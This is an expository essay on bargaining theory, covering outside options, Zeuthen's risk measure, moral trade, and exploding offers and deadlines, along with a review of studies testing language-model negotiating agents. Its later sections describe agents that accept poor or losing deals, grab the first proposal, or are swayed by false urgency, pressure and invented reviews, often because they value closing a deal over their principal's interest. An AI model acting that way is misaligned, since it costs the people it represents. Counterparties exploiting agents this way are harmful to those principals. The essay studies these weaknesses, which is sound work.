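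The buyer's most profitable demand in the earlier table was an offer of $17,200. Suppose the seller also has a firm offer of $17,300 from someone else. Once she is convinced that the first buyer will never raise his offer, she leaves and takes the $17,300. Looking stubborn now loses him the house instead of winning it at his price. A rational buyer will want her to know that he can compromise, and they can then settle at about $18,000. In ordinary bargaining, the second offer would not have raised the price above $18,000, but here it is worth up to $800 to her.

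Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one side has an outside option, or when the option may appear only later. But an outside option protects its holder only up to the option's value. If some stubborn buyers offer $17,400, a rational buyer can imitate them, because the seller would rather accept that than leave.

An agreement bonus can remove this protection too. If the agent earns its bonus on a sale to either buyer, it still prefers the other buyer's $17,300 to the hardliner's $17,200. But if its job is to close with the hardliner, and someone else would handle the other sale, any bonus above $100 makes it accept the hardliner's offer. An outside option helps the principal only if the agent will use it, so tests of exit discipline matter even for agents that never go below a stated minimum.

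Theorists are still working out how outside options and reputation interact. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) considers a buyer whose valuation and outside option are both private. If committed bargainers are very rare, and there are enough different types of buyer and of committed bargainer, the two sides no longer hold out against each other for a long time. The seller names a price below a limit that depends on the lowest valuation and the lowest outside option a buyer might have, and the buyer immediately accepts or leaves.

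### Who has more to lose

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a way to measure how willing each side is to risk a breakdown in 1930, well before game theorists took up the problem. A side's willingness is

(value of its own proposal − value of the other side's proposal) / (value of its own proposal − value of no deal).

Under Zeuthen's rule, the side with the lower risk limit makes the next concession. A side's risk limit is what it loses by giving in divided by what it loses if the talks fail. This ratio is also the highest chance of breakdown that the side should accept to get its own terms.

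Suppose the buyer offers $17,000 and the seller asks for $19,500. The seller would gain $3,500 at her price and $1,000 at his, so accepting his offer would lose her 2,500/3,500, or 71%, of her gain. The buyer would gain $3,000 at his price and $500 at hers, so accepting her offer would lose him 2,500/3,000, or 83%. Her percentage is lower, which means she has more to lose if the talks fail. She should therefore concede, but only enough to make his percentage the lower one, by asking for just under $19,000. Then it is his turn to concede, and if both keep to the rule they end at $18,000, the Nash solution.

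An agreement bonus makes the seller's agent give in at a lower risk of the buyer walking away. With a $10,000 bonus, accepting the buyer's offer is worth $11,000 to the agent and holding out successfully is worth $13,500, so the risk above which it should accept falls from 71% to 19%. If both sides follow the rule and know about the bonus, each extra dollar of bonus lowers the final price by 50 cents. A $1,000 bonus lowers the price to $17,500, and a $4,000 bonus lowers it to $16,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus without his making any commitment.

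Zeuthen's measure and the outside option principle give different results when the alternative is weak. In the example, a second offer of $17,000 raises the seller's figure to 100%, since the first buyer's terms are then no better for her than leaving. The final price under Zeuthen's rule rises to $18,500, although under the principle it should stay at $18,000. The results differ because the principle assumes that talks end only when somebody chooses to leave, which makes an alternative that nobody would choose irrelevant. Zeuthen's measure assumes that talks can also collapse against both sides' wishes, because tempers fail or the deadline for a loan passes. The seller may then end up with her second offer, so its value matters.

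The rule also assumes that both sides know each other's values and follow the rule. If the buyer kept repeating $17,000, the seller would come down to just under $19,000 and stop, and the sale would fail.

### Refusing to compromise over moral values

People also bargain about what is right. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, while Paul likes meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor, and both think the bargain makes the world better. Ord calls the improvement each side sees its "moral surplus" and notes that they may lose a considerable part of it depending on how they negotiate.

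Each party can refuse any deal that is worse for them than the default, which is what would happen without a trade. Sometimes every obvious deal is worse than the default for someone. In one of Ord's examples, two people could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one project, but each thinks that helping with the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. Their refusals are honest warnings, but they might still agree to toss a coin to choose the project. If each values working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 18 and teaming up on the other's at 8, the coin toss is worth 13 to each of them. A payment to a charity chosen by the person whose project isn't picked could also work. So a zone of possible agreement may exist even when someone has sincerely refused every proposal so far.

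How much a group loses by refusing a compromise depends on what it values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, describes a society in which most people want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. But compromise may gain little if both groups value resources in strict proportion to their amount, however distant, and each has its own exact idea of how to use them. For example, two people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

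A group that values compromise little more than no deal loses little if talks break down. Suppose purists and moderates each control half of some resources, and each scores outcomes from 0 to 100 by its own values. Without a deal, each gets 50. The moderates propose a shared society that scores 90 for them and 52 for the purists. The purists propose a version closer to their ideal that scores 60 for them and 70 for the moderates. By Zeuthen's measure, the purists should accept up to an 80% risk of breakdown to get their version, and the moderates only 50% to get theirs. The moderates therefore give way, because their openness to compromise puts them in the weaker position.

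Strictly speaking, the purists' threat to leave is still a threat in Schelling's sense, because they would get 52 by accepting the moderates' offer and 50 by leaving. But the difference is only 2 points, so a small commitment is enough to make them leave. Pride or a promise to their followers might be enough.

Walking away returns the other side to the default, but carrying out a threat to do harm can leave it much worse off than that. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about such threats than about threats to withhold something good, because causing a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same sacrifice by the threatener. They calculate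 that if 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, the future would lose at most 2 percentage points of its value to someone who weighs good and bad equally. To someone who gives bad outcomes 100 times the weight, that future would be worse than nothing. They also doubt that any legal system could reliably rule out such threats while being stable and acceptable to every side. Schelling had suggested the narrower protection of sending negotiators who have no authority to discuss anything outside the agenda. For example, a delegate who may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars can't give in to a threat about some other tariff.

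If hard values win concessions, groups have a reason to acquire them or pretend to have them. In Ord's simplest example, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. To trade safely, the person paying needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the meat-eater would have kept eating meat without the deal. A contract can't provide that confidence, and even the meat-eater may not know what he would have done. The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* applies the idea to a neighbour who announces an extension that would block someone's view of the sea. The owner of the view can't tell whether the neighbour truly wants to build. If he does, and the view is worth more than the extension, both gain when the owner pays him not to. If he invented the plan to get the money, the same payment rewards extortion and encourages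 more of it.

Ord doesn't expect such incentives to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering trades if they believed the offers made things worse. Short agreements between people who know each other's character also reduce the problem. These points are less reassuring for large groups that bargain once over something permanent. Forethought points out that timing may matter in such bargains. Many people would be content with a modest amount of resources today, but once they are very rich, they may value each further gain as much as the last and be much harder to satisfy.

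Hardening also stops being an advantage once both sides do it. If the moderates trained themselves, or the AI delegates that bargain for them, to score the shared society at 52 as well, they would no longer be the side that gives way. But neither group would then have much reason to avoid a breakdown, which would be a loss of 40 points by the moderates' original values.

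## Artificial deadlines and exploding offers

Suppose the house buyer says on Tuesday that his offer ends at midnight. If his bank will withdraw the loan then, the deadline binds both sides, because no sale can happen on Wednesday and the $4,000 surplus disappears. If he picked midnight himself and could extend the deadline, he has made an exploding offer.

An exploding offer is a walk-away threat with a deadline. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, Ozyurt (2015) splits such an offer into a threat to concede nothing more and a threat to leave unless the other side accepts. In Ozyurt's model, as in Abreu and Gul's, the threats are believable because a rational bargainer can imitate a stubborn one.

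### When the deadline binds both sides

People tend to settle late. In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker described a "deadline effect" in laboratory bargaining with a time limit. Agreements bunched in the final moments, and this pattern varied much less between experiments than the terms of the agreements did. In a sample of court cases that Williams studied in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial.

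Waiting this long is risky, since a slow bank or a missing document can ruin the deal. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) explains the delay by adding a deadline to the waiting game between bargainers who may be stubborn. Neither side knows exactly when the deadline will arrive. Both therefore practise brinkmanship, holding out at a growing risk of losing the deal in the hope that the other gives in first.

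The waiting game between the buyer who offers $17,600 and the seller who asks for $18,400 shows why deals bunch near the deadline. The buyer gains $1,600 if she accepts his price and $800 more if he accepts hers. With no deadline, she is willing to wait if there is about a 3% chance each day that he will give way. If the loan also has about a 10% chance of lapsing each day, each extra day costs her about $160 in risk and $23 in delay, so she will wait only if his chance of giving way rises to roughly 20% a day. The same is true for him, so most concessions come when the deadline is close. Sometimes the loan lapses first, and they lose the sale even though both would have compromised.

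A shared deadline can also make the split more even. Fanning finds that if stubborn types are very rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, however impatient each side is. In Abreu and Gul's model, which has no deadline, a buyer who loses 5% a week by waiting gets two thirds of the surplus when bargaining with a seller who loses 10%. A 10% daily risk of losing the deal adds about 70% a week to both sides' impatience, raising their rates to 75% and 80%. By Abreu and Gul's formula, the buyer's share then falls to about 52%.

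An invented deadline may do the opposite, because it is meant to make only one side feel the risk. Suppose both sides lose 10% a week by waiting, which would normally mean an even split. If only the seller faced the extra 70%, the same formula would give the buyer 89%. This is only a rough guide to a bluff, because the formula assumes the two sides understand each other's position. A seller who understood the buyer's position would know she had nothing to fear.

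Fanning's main model requires some uncertainty about when time runs out, but a deadline at a known time can have the same effect. In a supplement, Fanning gives the example of transfer deadlines in professional sport. Two teams may agree on a player's transfer before midnight and still lose the deal because one of them doesn't finish the paperwork in time. Each minute of holding out therefore adds to the risk of losing the deal, even though both teams know the deadline.

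### What time pressure does to people

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of many earlier studies. People under high time pressure were more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement. Time pressure affected their strategy more when the deadline was near and the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was inflexible and bargained hard. A hardliner who adds a deadline may therefore gain less from it than a milder negotiator would, at least against people.

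A later experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019), varied how long pairs had to bargain. First proposals, concessions and settlements were much the same, but pairs with less time failed to agree more often and were less likely to settle on an equal split. The increase in failures was larger for pairs whose first proposals clashed more. This makes sense if people concede at their usual pace and run out of time. The 1998 review also combined several forms of time pressure, some of which may make people hurry without cutting the talks short.

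Negotiators with a deadline of their own often hide it for fear of looking weak. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) argues that this is a mistake. If the seller has to stop negotiating on Friday, the buyer has to stop then too. A buyer who doesn't know about the deadline may plan to raise his offer slowly over two weeks, in which case they would both lose the sale. If the seller tells him, he has to move faster. People miss this because they think about how the deadline constrains them and forget that it constrains the other side too.

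Moore's advice applies to deadlines that end the talks for everyone. If the seller could keep negotiating after Friday but needs the money by then, telling the buyer so would only show him that delay hurts her more than him.

### How an exploding offer stops a search

An invented deadline usually works by stopping the other side from looking for something better. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) studies sellers who make it harder for a customer to look elsewhere and then come back. A seller can do this with an exploding offer, a discount for buying now, or a fee to keep the offer open. The seller must be able to tell a returning customer from a new one. Armstrong and Zhou's *Exploding offers* mentions job offers, doorstep sales, life insurance, car dealers, and websites that recognise returning visitors by their cookies.

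For example, a woman is selling a used bicycle, and a buyer makes an offer that would leave her $50 better off than keeping it. He says the offer expires now. If she refuses, there is an 80% chance that another buyer will turn up, with an offer equally likely to be worth $40 or $80 to her. Otherwise nobody comes and she gains nothing.

If the deadline is real, refusing gives her a 40% chance of $80 and a 40% chance of $40, or $48 on average, so she should take the $50.

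If he is bluffing, the $50 will still be there tomorrow, so by waiting she gets $80 in 40% of cases and $50 in the other 60%, an average of $62. If she thinks he is as likely to be bluffing as not, waiting is worth $55, halfway between that $62 and the $48 she would average if the deadline is real, and she should refuse. She should accept only if she is at least 86% sure that the deadline is real.

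With these numbers, believing a false deadline is also the more expensive mistake, costing her $12 on average, while refusing a genuine last chance costs her $2. If the chance of another buyer were only 20%, however, waiting would be worth $12 with a real deadline and $53 with a false one, so she should accept even if the deadline were as likely to be false as real.

The buyer gains a lot if the seller believes him. An open offer of $50 would get him the bicycle only 60% of the time, because she would wait and sometimes find the better buyer. The exploding offer would get him the bicycle for certain, and he could even lower the price to $48, since that is all she expects to get from waiting.

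### What an agreement bonus changes

Suppose an AI agent is selling the bicycle and values closing a sale with anyone at an extra b dollars. Accepting now is worth $50 + b to the agent. If there is a 50% chance that the deadline is a bluff, waiting is worth $55 + 0.9b, because there is a 10% chance that the deadline is real and no other buyer turns up. The agent therefore accepts if b is above $50, even though its principal would do better on average by waiting.

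A much smaller bonus is enough to make the agent accept if it earns the bonus only by closing with this buyer. It would then keep only a 30% chance of the bonus by waiting, so it would accept if b were above about $7. This makes an agent told to "close this deal" easier to rush than one told to sell the bicycle.

A bonus also lets the buyer offer less when the deadline is real. Refusing leaves a 20% chance of no sale, so an agent that gets a bonus of b from any sale will accept $48 minus a fifth of b. With a bonus of $50, it will accept an offer worth $38 to the principal. Any sensible seller would have accepted $48, so the bonus accounts for only $10 of the buyer's gain.

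### What happens if she comes back

If buyer and seller would both gain from a sale of the bicycle today, they would normally gain from one tomorrow too, so the deadline might well be false unless the seller can commit to it. Even if it is false, the same offer may not be there tomorrow. Armstrong and Zhou (2016), in the published version of *Search Deterrence*, point out that customers who come back reveal that they have found nothing good elsewhere. A seller who hasn't committed to a policy can use this against them by raising the price. In many cases the result is the same as if the seller had been forced to make an exploding offer.

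The bicycle buyer can reason the same way. If the seller comes back, she didn't get the $80 offer, which leaves a two-thirds chance that she has a $40 offer and a one-third chance that she has nothing. Suppose the bicycle is worth $55 more to him than to her. He would gain $15 by offering her $40, which she would certainly accept. If he offered almost nothing, he would get the bicycle only a third of the time but gain about $18 on average, so he makes the lower offer. Waiting is then worth only $48 to her, the same as if his first offer had really expired.

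Waiting is safer for the seller if the buyer wants the bicycle more. If the bicycle is worth $100 more to him than to her, he does better by offering $40 to a seller who returns than by risking the sale. Waiting is then worth $56 to her, so she should refuse the $50.

Pan and Zhao (2019), whose model builds on Armstrong and Zhou's, show that a discount for buying immediately can lead to the same outcome as an exploding offer if the seller is fully committed and the later price is high enough. They also find that taking away the seller's power to commit affects the two tactics differently.

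Armstrong and Zhou find that, under fairly mild conditions, a single seller profits by discouraging customers from shopping around, but that sellers can end up worse off when all of them do it. Customers lose too, because they buy products that suit them less well and often pay more.

### When short deadlines backfire

The bicycle buyer can also lose by setting a deadline. If his exploding offer is worth $45 to the seller, she refuses it because waiting is worth $48, and he never gets the bicycle. If he left the same $45 offer open, he would get it 60% of the time. Lippman and Mamer (2012), in *Exploding Offers*, study the choice between exploding and open offers for a buyer facing a seller who has limited time to sell an asset. They ask which kind of offer is more likely to succeed at a given price, and conclude that "almost anything can occur."

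An open offer also helps the person who makes it by keeping the other side from settling for a worse one. The bicycle seller, holding a $45 offer, will turn down a rival's $40, which she would have to take if she had no other offer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Delay your offer not your deadline* describes a model in which both sides keep looking for alternatives. In the model, a good fallback makes the other side choosier about rival offers, but a long deadline also gives it more time to find a better one. The article advises making the offer later instead of leaving it open for longer.

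People may also punish someone who has rushed them. *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way* (Lau, Bart and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments based on hiring. A proposer chose between an exploding offer, which the responder had to answer before learning whether a better alternative would arrive, and an extended offer, which left time to find out. A responder who accepted could then change the proposer's payoff, much as a new employee can work hard or do the minimum.

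In experiments, a large share of proposers made exploding offers and earned substantially less as a result. Most of the loss came from responders who accepted the offer and then retaliated. Proposers used the tactic less when the experimenters prompted them to think through the outcomes first.

The risk of retaliation gives people some protection that an AI agent may lack. If an agent accepts a rushed offer without resentment, and its principal never sees the conversation, the counterparty has little reason to hold back. Retaliation also requires a continuing relationship, such as the one between an employer and an employee, which a one-time sale of a bicycle doesn't create.

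### How a few eager people can hurry a whole market

Exploding offers can spread until almost everyone has to decide too early. In the United States, hospitals used to make offers to future gastroenterologists two years before the job began, often with very short deadlines. Many employers would have preferred to wait but feared competitors would take the best candidates first. In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested which rules would make it safe to wait.

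Each experimental market had five firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six applicants. Each applicant received a new score in periods 1, 4 and 7 of a nine-period market, and the sum of the three scores determined the applicant's final ranking and quality, from 1 to 6. If a firm hired an applicant, each earned the product of their two qualities, at 10 cents a point. Matching the best firm with the best applicant, and so on down the rankings, gives the firms 70 points in total. Random matching would give them 52.5 on average, so hiring before all the scores were in could lose up to about a quarter of the gains.

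Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules, using students at Harvard Business School who each played 20 markets in a row:

- Firms could make exploding offers, and an acceptance was final.
- Firms could make only open offers, which an applicant could hold until the last period.
- Firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted one could switch to a better firm for a fee of one point.

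Hiring stayed inefficiently early only under the first set of rules. Under the other two, it moved later and matches improved. A cheap right to withdraw was enough to solve the problem, even though firms could still set deadlines. The bicycle seller would benefit too. If she could accept the $50 and cancel later for $1, she would expect $61.60, almost as much as if the offer stayed open.

Universities already use a similar rule for graduate students. More than 350 American universities subscribe to a resolution that gives students until 15 April to answer offers. Students who are pressed to decide sooner may accept each offer and later resign from all but one. By contrast, law students who accept exploding offers from appellate judges almost never back out. But a short deadline doesn't always make a market start too early. Many economics departments give new hires short deadlines, yet that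 market has largely opened at the same winter meetings for years.

Niederle and Roth also explain how the problem can start with a few cautious applicants who won't refuse an offer unless they already have a better one. If offers can explode and acceptances are final, weaker firms have a reason to approach these applicants early. Stronger firms then see that they are losing good candidates and start making early offers too. At that point, even applicants who would have been happy to wait are better off accepting. If offers stay open, the cautious applicants do little harm, because they can hold an offer while they keep looking.

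An AI agent that is strongly averse to ending up without a deal resembles these cautious applicants. If many people used such agents, counterparties would have more reason to set short deadlines for everyone, including people who bargain for themselves. Nobody has tested this in a market of AI agents, but the mechanism requires only that some participants are reluctant to refuse offers and that others know it.

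### Language models racing a clock

A counterparty can rush an agent only if the agent reacts to time, and language models react to it unreliably. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to settle seven issues, including salary, holidays and location. Each agent had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points.

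The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. In the control condition, the agents learned the time limit once, at the start. In the "time-aware" condition, before each reply, they also saw how many seconds were left. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each time limit in each condition.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, 12 of the 300 control pairs (4%) reached a deal. When the agents could see the time, 97 pairs (32%) did. The offers hardly differed, but the odds of an agent accepting one were more than six times as high when it could see the time, after Sehgal and colleagues controlled for the time limit and how good the offer was.

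The control agents were not desperate to agree. They let the time run out even though the last offers they discussed were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, compared with 9,000 for their outside options. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model closed 98–100% of its deals, so it could evidently negotiate to a limit it could count.

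*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) describes a similar failure in theory. In its model, a bargainer with a perfect memory would accept immediately, but one who has lost track of time may miss a real deadline by rejecting an offer in the final period without realising that it is the last. Such a bargainer also cannot be rushed.

Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder. At every turn, they told the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. This led to more deals than the countdown did, even though it gave no information about how much time was left. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped much less, raising closure for the same model from 2% to 7% in a later set of runs. Telling the model to calculate the remaining time before each reply raised closure from 2% to 36%. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1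 less than a countdown did and slightly hurt GPT-5-mini.

The effect of the countdown also varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4.1's closure rate from 45% to 72%, while Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, stayed at about 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in either condition, and Sehgal and colleagues suspect its main difficulty was the negotiation itself. They had no human comparison group, so people given a single warning at the start might also have run out of time.

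These results show that a few words about time can change whether a model agrees, but not that one side can use those words to take more of the surplus. Both agents saw the same cue, and the deadline ended the talks for both. Seeing the countdown barely changed the two sides' combined points, and that total doesn't show whether one side gained at the other's expense. More urgency helped most of these pairs, because they had been losing deals worth far more than their alternatives.

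Still, the urgent sentence appeared at the top of the other side's message, where a real counterparty could have written it. To test whether this is a weakness, an experimenter would have to let one side invent a deadline, keep its offer open after the deadline passes, and compare the other agent's gain with its gain when nobody mentions time. Liu's test of consumer agents came closer to this, and the result was fairly reassuring because a false deadline hardly changed how often the agents broke their principals' instructions. But an agent can obey every instruction and still give up most of the surplus by accepting too soon. SovereignNegotiation-Bench, another test of negotiating agents, also includes false urgency.

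### Taking the first offer without being rushed

A seller doesn't need an exploding offer if the buyer's agent stops searching on its own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought meals or building work for customers from AI agents representing businesses. An assistant could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. Its instructions were to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

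The assistants chose the first proposal to arrive 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The order in which businesses replied mattered more than their place in the search results, since being listed at the top had little effect on most of the stronger models.

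Taking the first proposal is harmless and saves time if all the proposals are equally good, but the habit is harmful when a better one is on its way. If an agent selling the bicycle immediately accepted the first $50 offer, even though the offer would stay open, it would cost its principal $12 on average, the same loss as from believing a false deadline.

With most models, the assistants also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many the search returned. Giving them more results made their choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an assistant to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals it then accepts.

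An assistant with an agreement bonus might accept the first proposal to avoid ending up with nothing, but so might one that has learned to finish tasks quickly or that doesn't consider waiting for other replies. The cause affects how the assistant would react to a hardliner. One that values agreement would probably also accept bad terms under pressure, while one that is merely hasty might readily refuse a bad first offer.

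A model can resist persuasion and still accept the first proposal it receives. Bansal and colleagues also let businesses use fake awards, invented customer reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, none of which involved a deadline. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it was one of the two models that accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

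## How language-model agents fare against opponents who will not move

In tests from 2025 and 2026, most leading models avoided deals below their principals' minimum, such as selling a house for $15,000 when the minimum was $16,000. But some gave up a large share of the surplus to a tougher opponent.

### Deals that an agent should refuse

Claims about how often models accept losing deals seem to conflict. Bergemann and colleagues begin by saying that leading models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when there is nothing to gain. They support this mainly with studies from 2024, but they found far fewer such deals in their own tournament.

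In the tournament, five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each played buyer and seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products. For 200 of those, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both. In these negotiations, each model exceeded its limit as a buyer at most 0.4% of the time. As sellers, the models went below their limits between 0% (OpenAI's o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the time.

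GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash sold below their limits only when o3 was the buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5%. Each seller faced five opponents equally often, so their overall averages were one-fifth as high, at 2.3% and 1.9%.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, which introduced TERMS-Bench, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never made losing deals. Thirteen models each bargained over a price 1,800 times against a program with a hidden limit, while GPT-5.2 put the program's moves into words. In a third of the negotiations, 7,800 in all, no deal could suit both sides. Only one of these ended in a deal, which Qwen3.6-Plus made.

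*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in games where five parties negotiate over a project with five open issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each. Each party has its own points for every option and a private minimum total. A deal needs four of the five votes, and one party secretly wants the talks to fail. With step-by-step reasoning on, at least one party had accepted less than its minimum in 14.7% of the agreements between GPT-5.4-Mini agents, compared with 67.8% with reasoning off. For Grok-4.1-Fast, the figures were 0% and 45.9%.

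Besides making these agents refuse, reasoning led to more deals in which nobody accepted less than their minimum. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini's agents agreed in 99.5% of games, but only about 32% of games ended in such a deal. That share rose to about 81% with reasoning. For Grok-4.1-Fast, it rose from 36% to 41.5%, although the agents reached fewer agreements in total.

| Test | What the agent had to judge | Losing deals |
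|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One price, with the gain or loss from accepting shown every round | 1 in 7,800 negotiations with no possible deal |
| Bergemann and colleagues | One price, with orders to calculate the gain before acting | 0–2.3% of negotiations with no possible deal |
| Liu, reasoning off or low | One amount, with a limit that sometimes changed during the talks | 1–26% of all negotiations |
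| Sarker and colleagues, reasoning on | A package of five issues | 0–14.7% of agreements |
| Sarker and colleagues, reasoning off | A package of five issues | 45.9–67.8% of agreements |

The percentages' different bases can't explain a gap this wide. A likelier reason is how much of the arithmetic the agents had to do themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' test, every message to the agent stated what it would gain or lose by accepting the current offer. Bergemann and colleagues told their agents to recall the limit and calculate the gain before deciding. A party in the five-issue game has to add five scores and compare the total with its minimum, and a model that answers without working this out will often get it wrong.

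Results from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model with no reasoning mode, support this explanation. It never made a losing deal in the 600 impossible negotiations of TERMS-Bench, where it could read its gain or loss directly. In a commercial version from the same paper, profit also depended on the resale value, the cost of fulfilling the order, a fixed overhead and the number of units. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of those negotiations, which the researchers considered too cautious, and 32.6% of the deals it made lost money. Mistakes explain both results, whereas an agent with a large agreement bonus might accept bad deals but would be unlikely to turn down so many good ones.

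That doesn't rule out a bonus in the five-issue games. In the games behind these figures, two of the four honest parties were told to treat any deal as a success if it met their minimum and kept their main priorities. Reasoning may have helped these agents add up their points, or reminded them of a limit they would otherwise have ignored to get a deal.

### Who ends the talks?

An agent can avoid bad deals even if it doesn't walk away when it should, because the talks may end for another reason. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agent itself ended between 6% and 100% of the impossible negotiations, depending on the model. Almost all the rest ended because the other side left or the rounds ran out.

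The program on the other side made this fairly likely. From halfway through the talks, it could leave whenever the agent's latest offer was worse for it than no deal. If prices can range over $100 and the agent's offer is $10 short of what the program could accept, the program has an 18% chance of leaving at the halfway point, rising to 50% by the last round. A human hardliner who thinks the agent might give in has no reason to leave like this and can keep asking.

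GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was one of the strongest bargainers in the test, but it went past its own limit in some of the impossible negotiations. None of these ended in agreement, so it must have made offers that were bad for its principal and still not good enough for the other side. A slightly more flexible opponent could have accepted some of these offers, leaving the principal with a losing deal.

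An agent can also show poor judgment by refusing too many deals. GPT-4o-mini never sold a house at a loss in this test, but it closed only 52% of the time when a deal was possible, while every other model closed more than 93%.

Models seem to recognise a bad deal more easily when the goods are realistic. Zhang and colleagues retested 11 of the models on products from Amazon's price history, with a description and a typical price for each, and none of them agreed to an impossible deal.

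### What a tough opponent wins

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament shows that two models can divide a surplus very unevenly even when both respect their limits. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept an average of 24% of the surplus in the deals it closed, but 11.6% when the seller was o3. On the $4,000 house surplus, 11.6% would be $464.

Some of this was the seller's advantage, since the seller always named the first price. When o3 bought from a copy of itself, the buyer kept only 32.3%. Both buyers faced the same seller, so the gap of about 21 percentage points between them better measures what Gemini-2.5-Flash lost by bargaining less well.

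Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer in the tournament. In each round it gave up 67% of the distance between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47% for o3, and its negotiations were the shortest. But it also had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86%, while o3 closed 98%. If it had placed a high value on closing, it should have closed more often than the others, so poor bargaining seems a better explanation for its concessions than an agreement bonus.

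As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth, compared with 30% when it was in the highest fifth. A low limit usually leaves less surplus to divide, so a buyer who concedes too fast has little room to recover. The share kept by o3 stayed between 44% and 50%.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately built tough opponents. Their program had six styles of behaviour, and most models won the least surplus against the one called "adversarial". Four in five of these opponents were aggressive, and their style was to apply pressure in messages and exploit an agent that conceded quickly. At each step, an opponent gave up some fraction of the distance between its last offer and its limit. If the agent had recently been conceding 10% of the price range per round, an aggressive adversarial opponent reduced the fraction it gave up by 26 percentage points, compared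 with 10 points for an aggressive opponent of the mildest styles.

These opponents bargain hard, but unlike the hardliners Schelling described, they have no fixed demand and may accept any offer within their limit at any time. They also never walk away from such an offer, so an agent that held out inside the zone of possible agreement risked only running out of rounds.

The wording of the messages mattered too. In each of two pairs of opponent styles, both styles followed the same pricing rules, but one used language that reflected its attitude and the other used neutral language. Every model did worse against the expressive style, even though the words never changed an offer and an agent could have ignored them without losing anything. The difference was about 6% of the surplus for Claude Opus 4.6 (about $250 on the house) and 1% for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages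 led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour erratic. The effect shrank when the agents could see a typical price for the product, which gave them something besides the opponent's tone to judge an offer by.

Uncertainty about the opponent hurt results more than the opponent's tone did, at least for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's results with a near-ideal strategy they had calculated for the test. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct odds for the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude closed 1% of the gap, and giving it the true values closed the rest. Grok 4.20 closed 18% of its gap with the odds and the remaining 82% with the true values. These models could bargain well once they knew how far the other side could go. A hardliner wins by hiding or misrepresenting that limit. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of information,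 so its problem was using the information it had.

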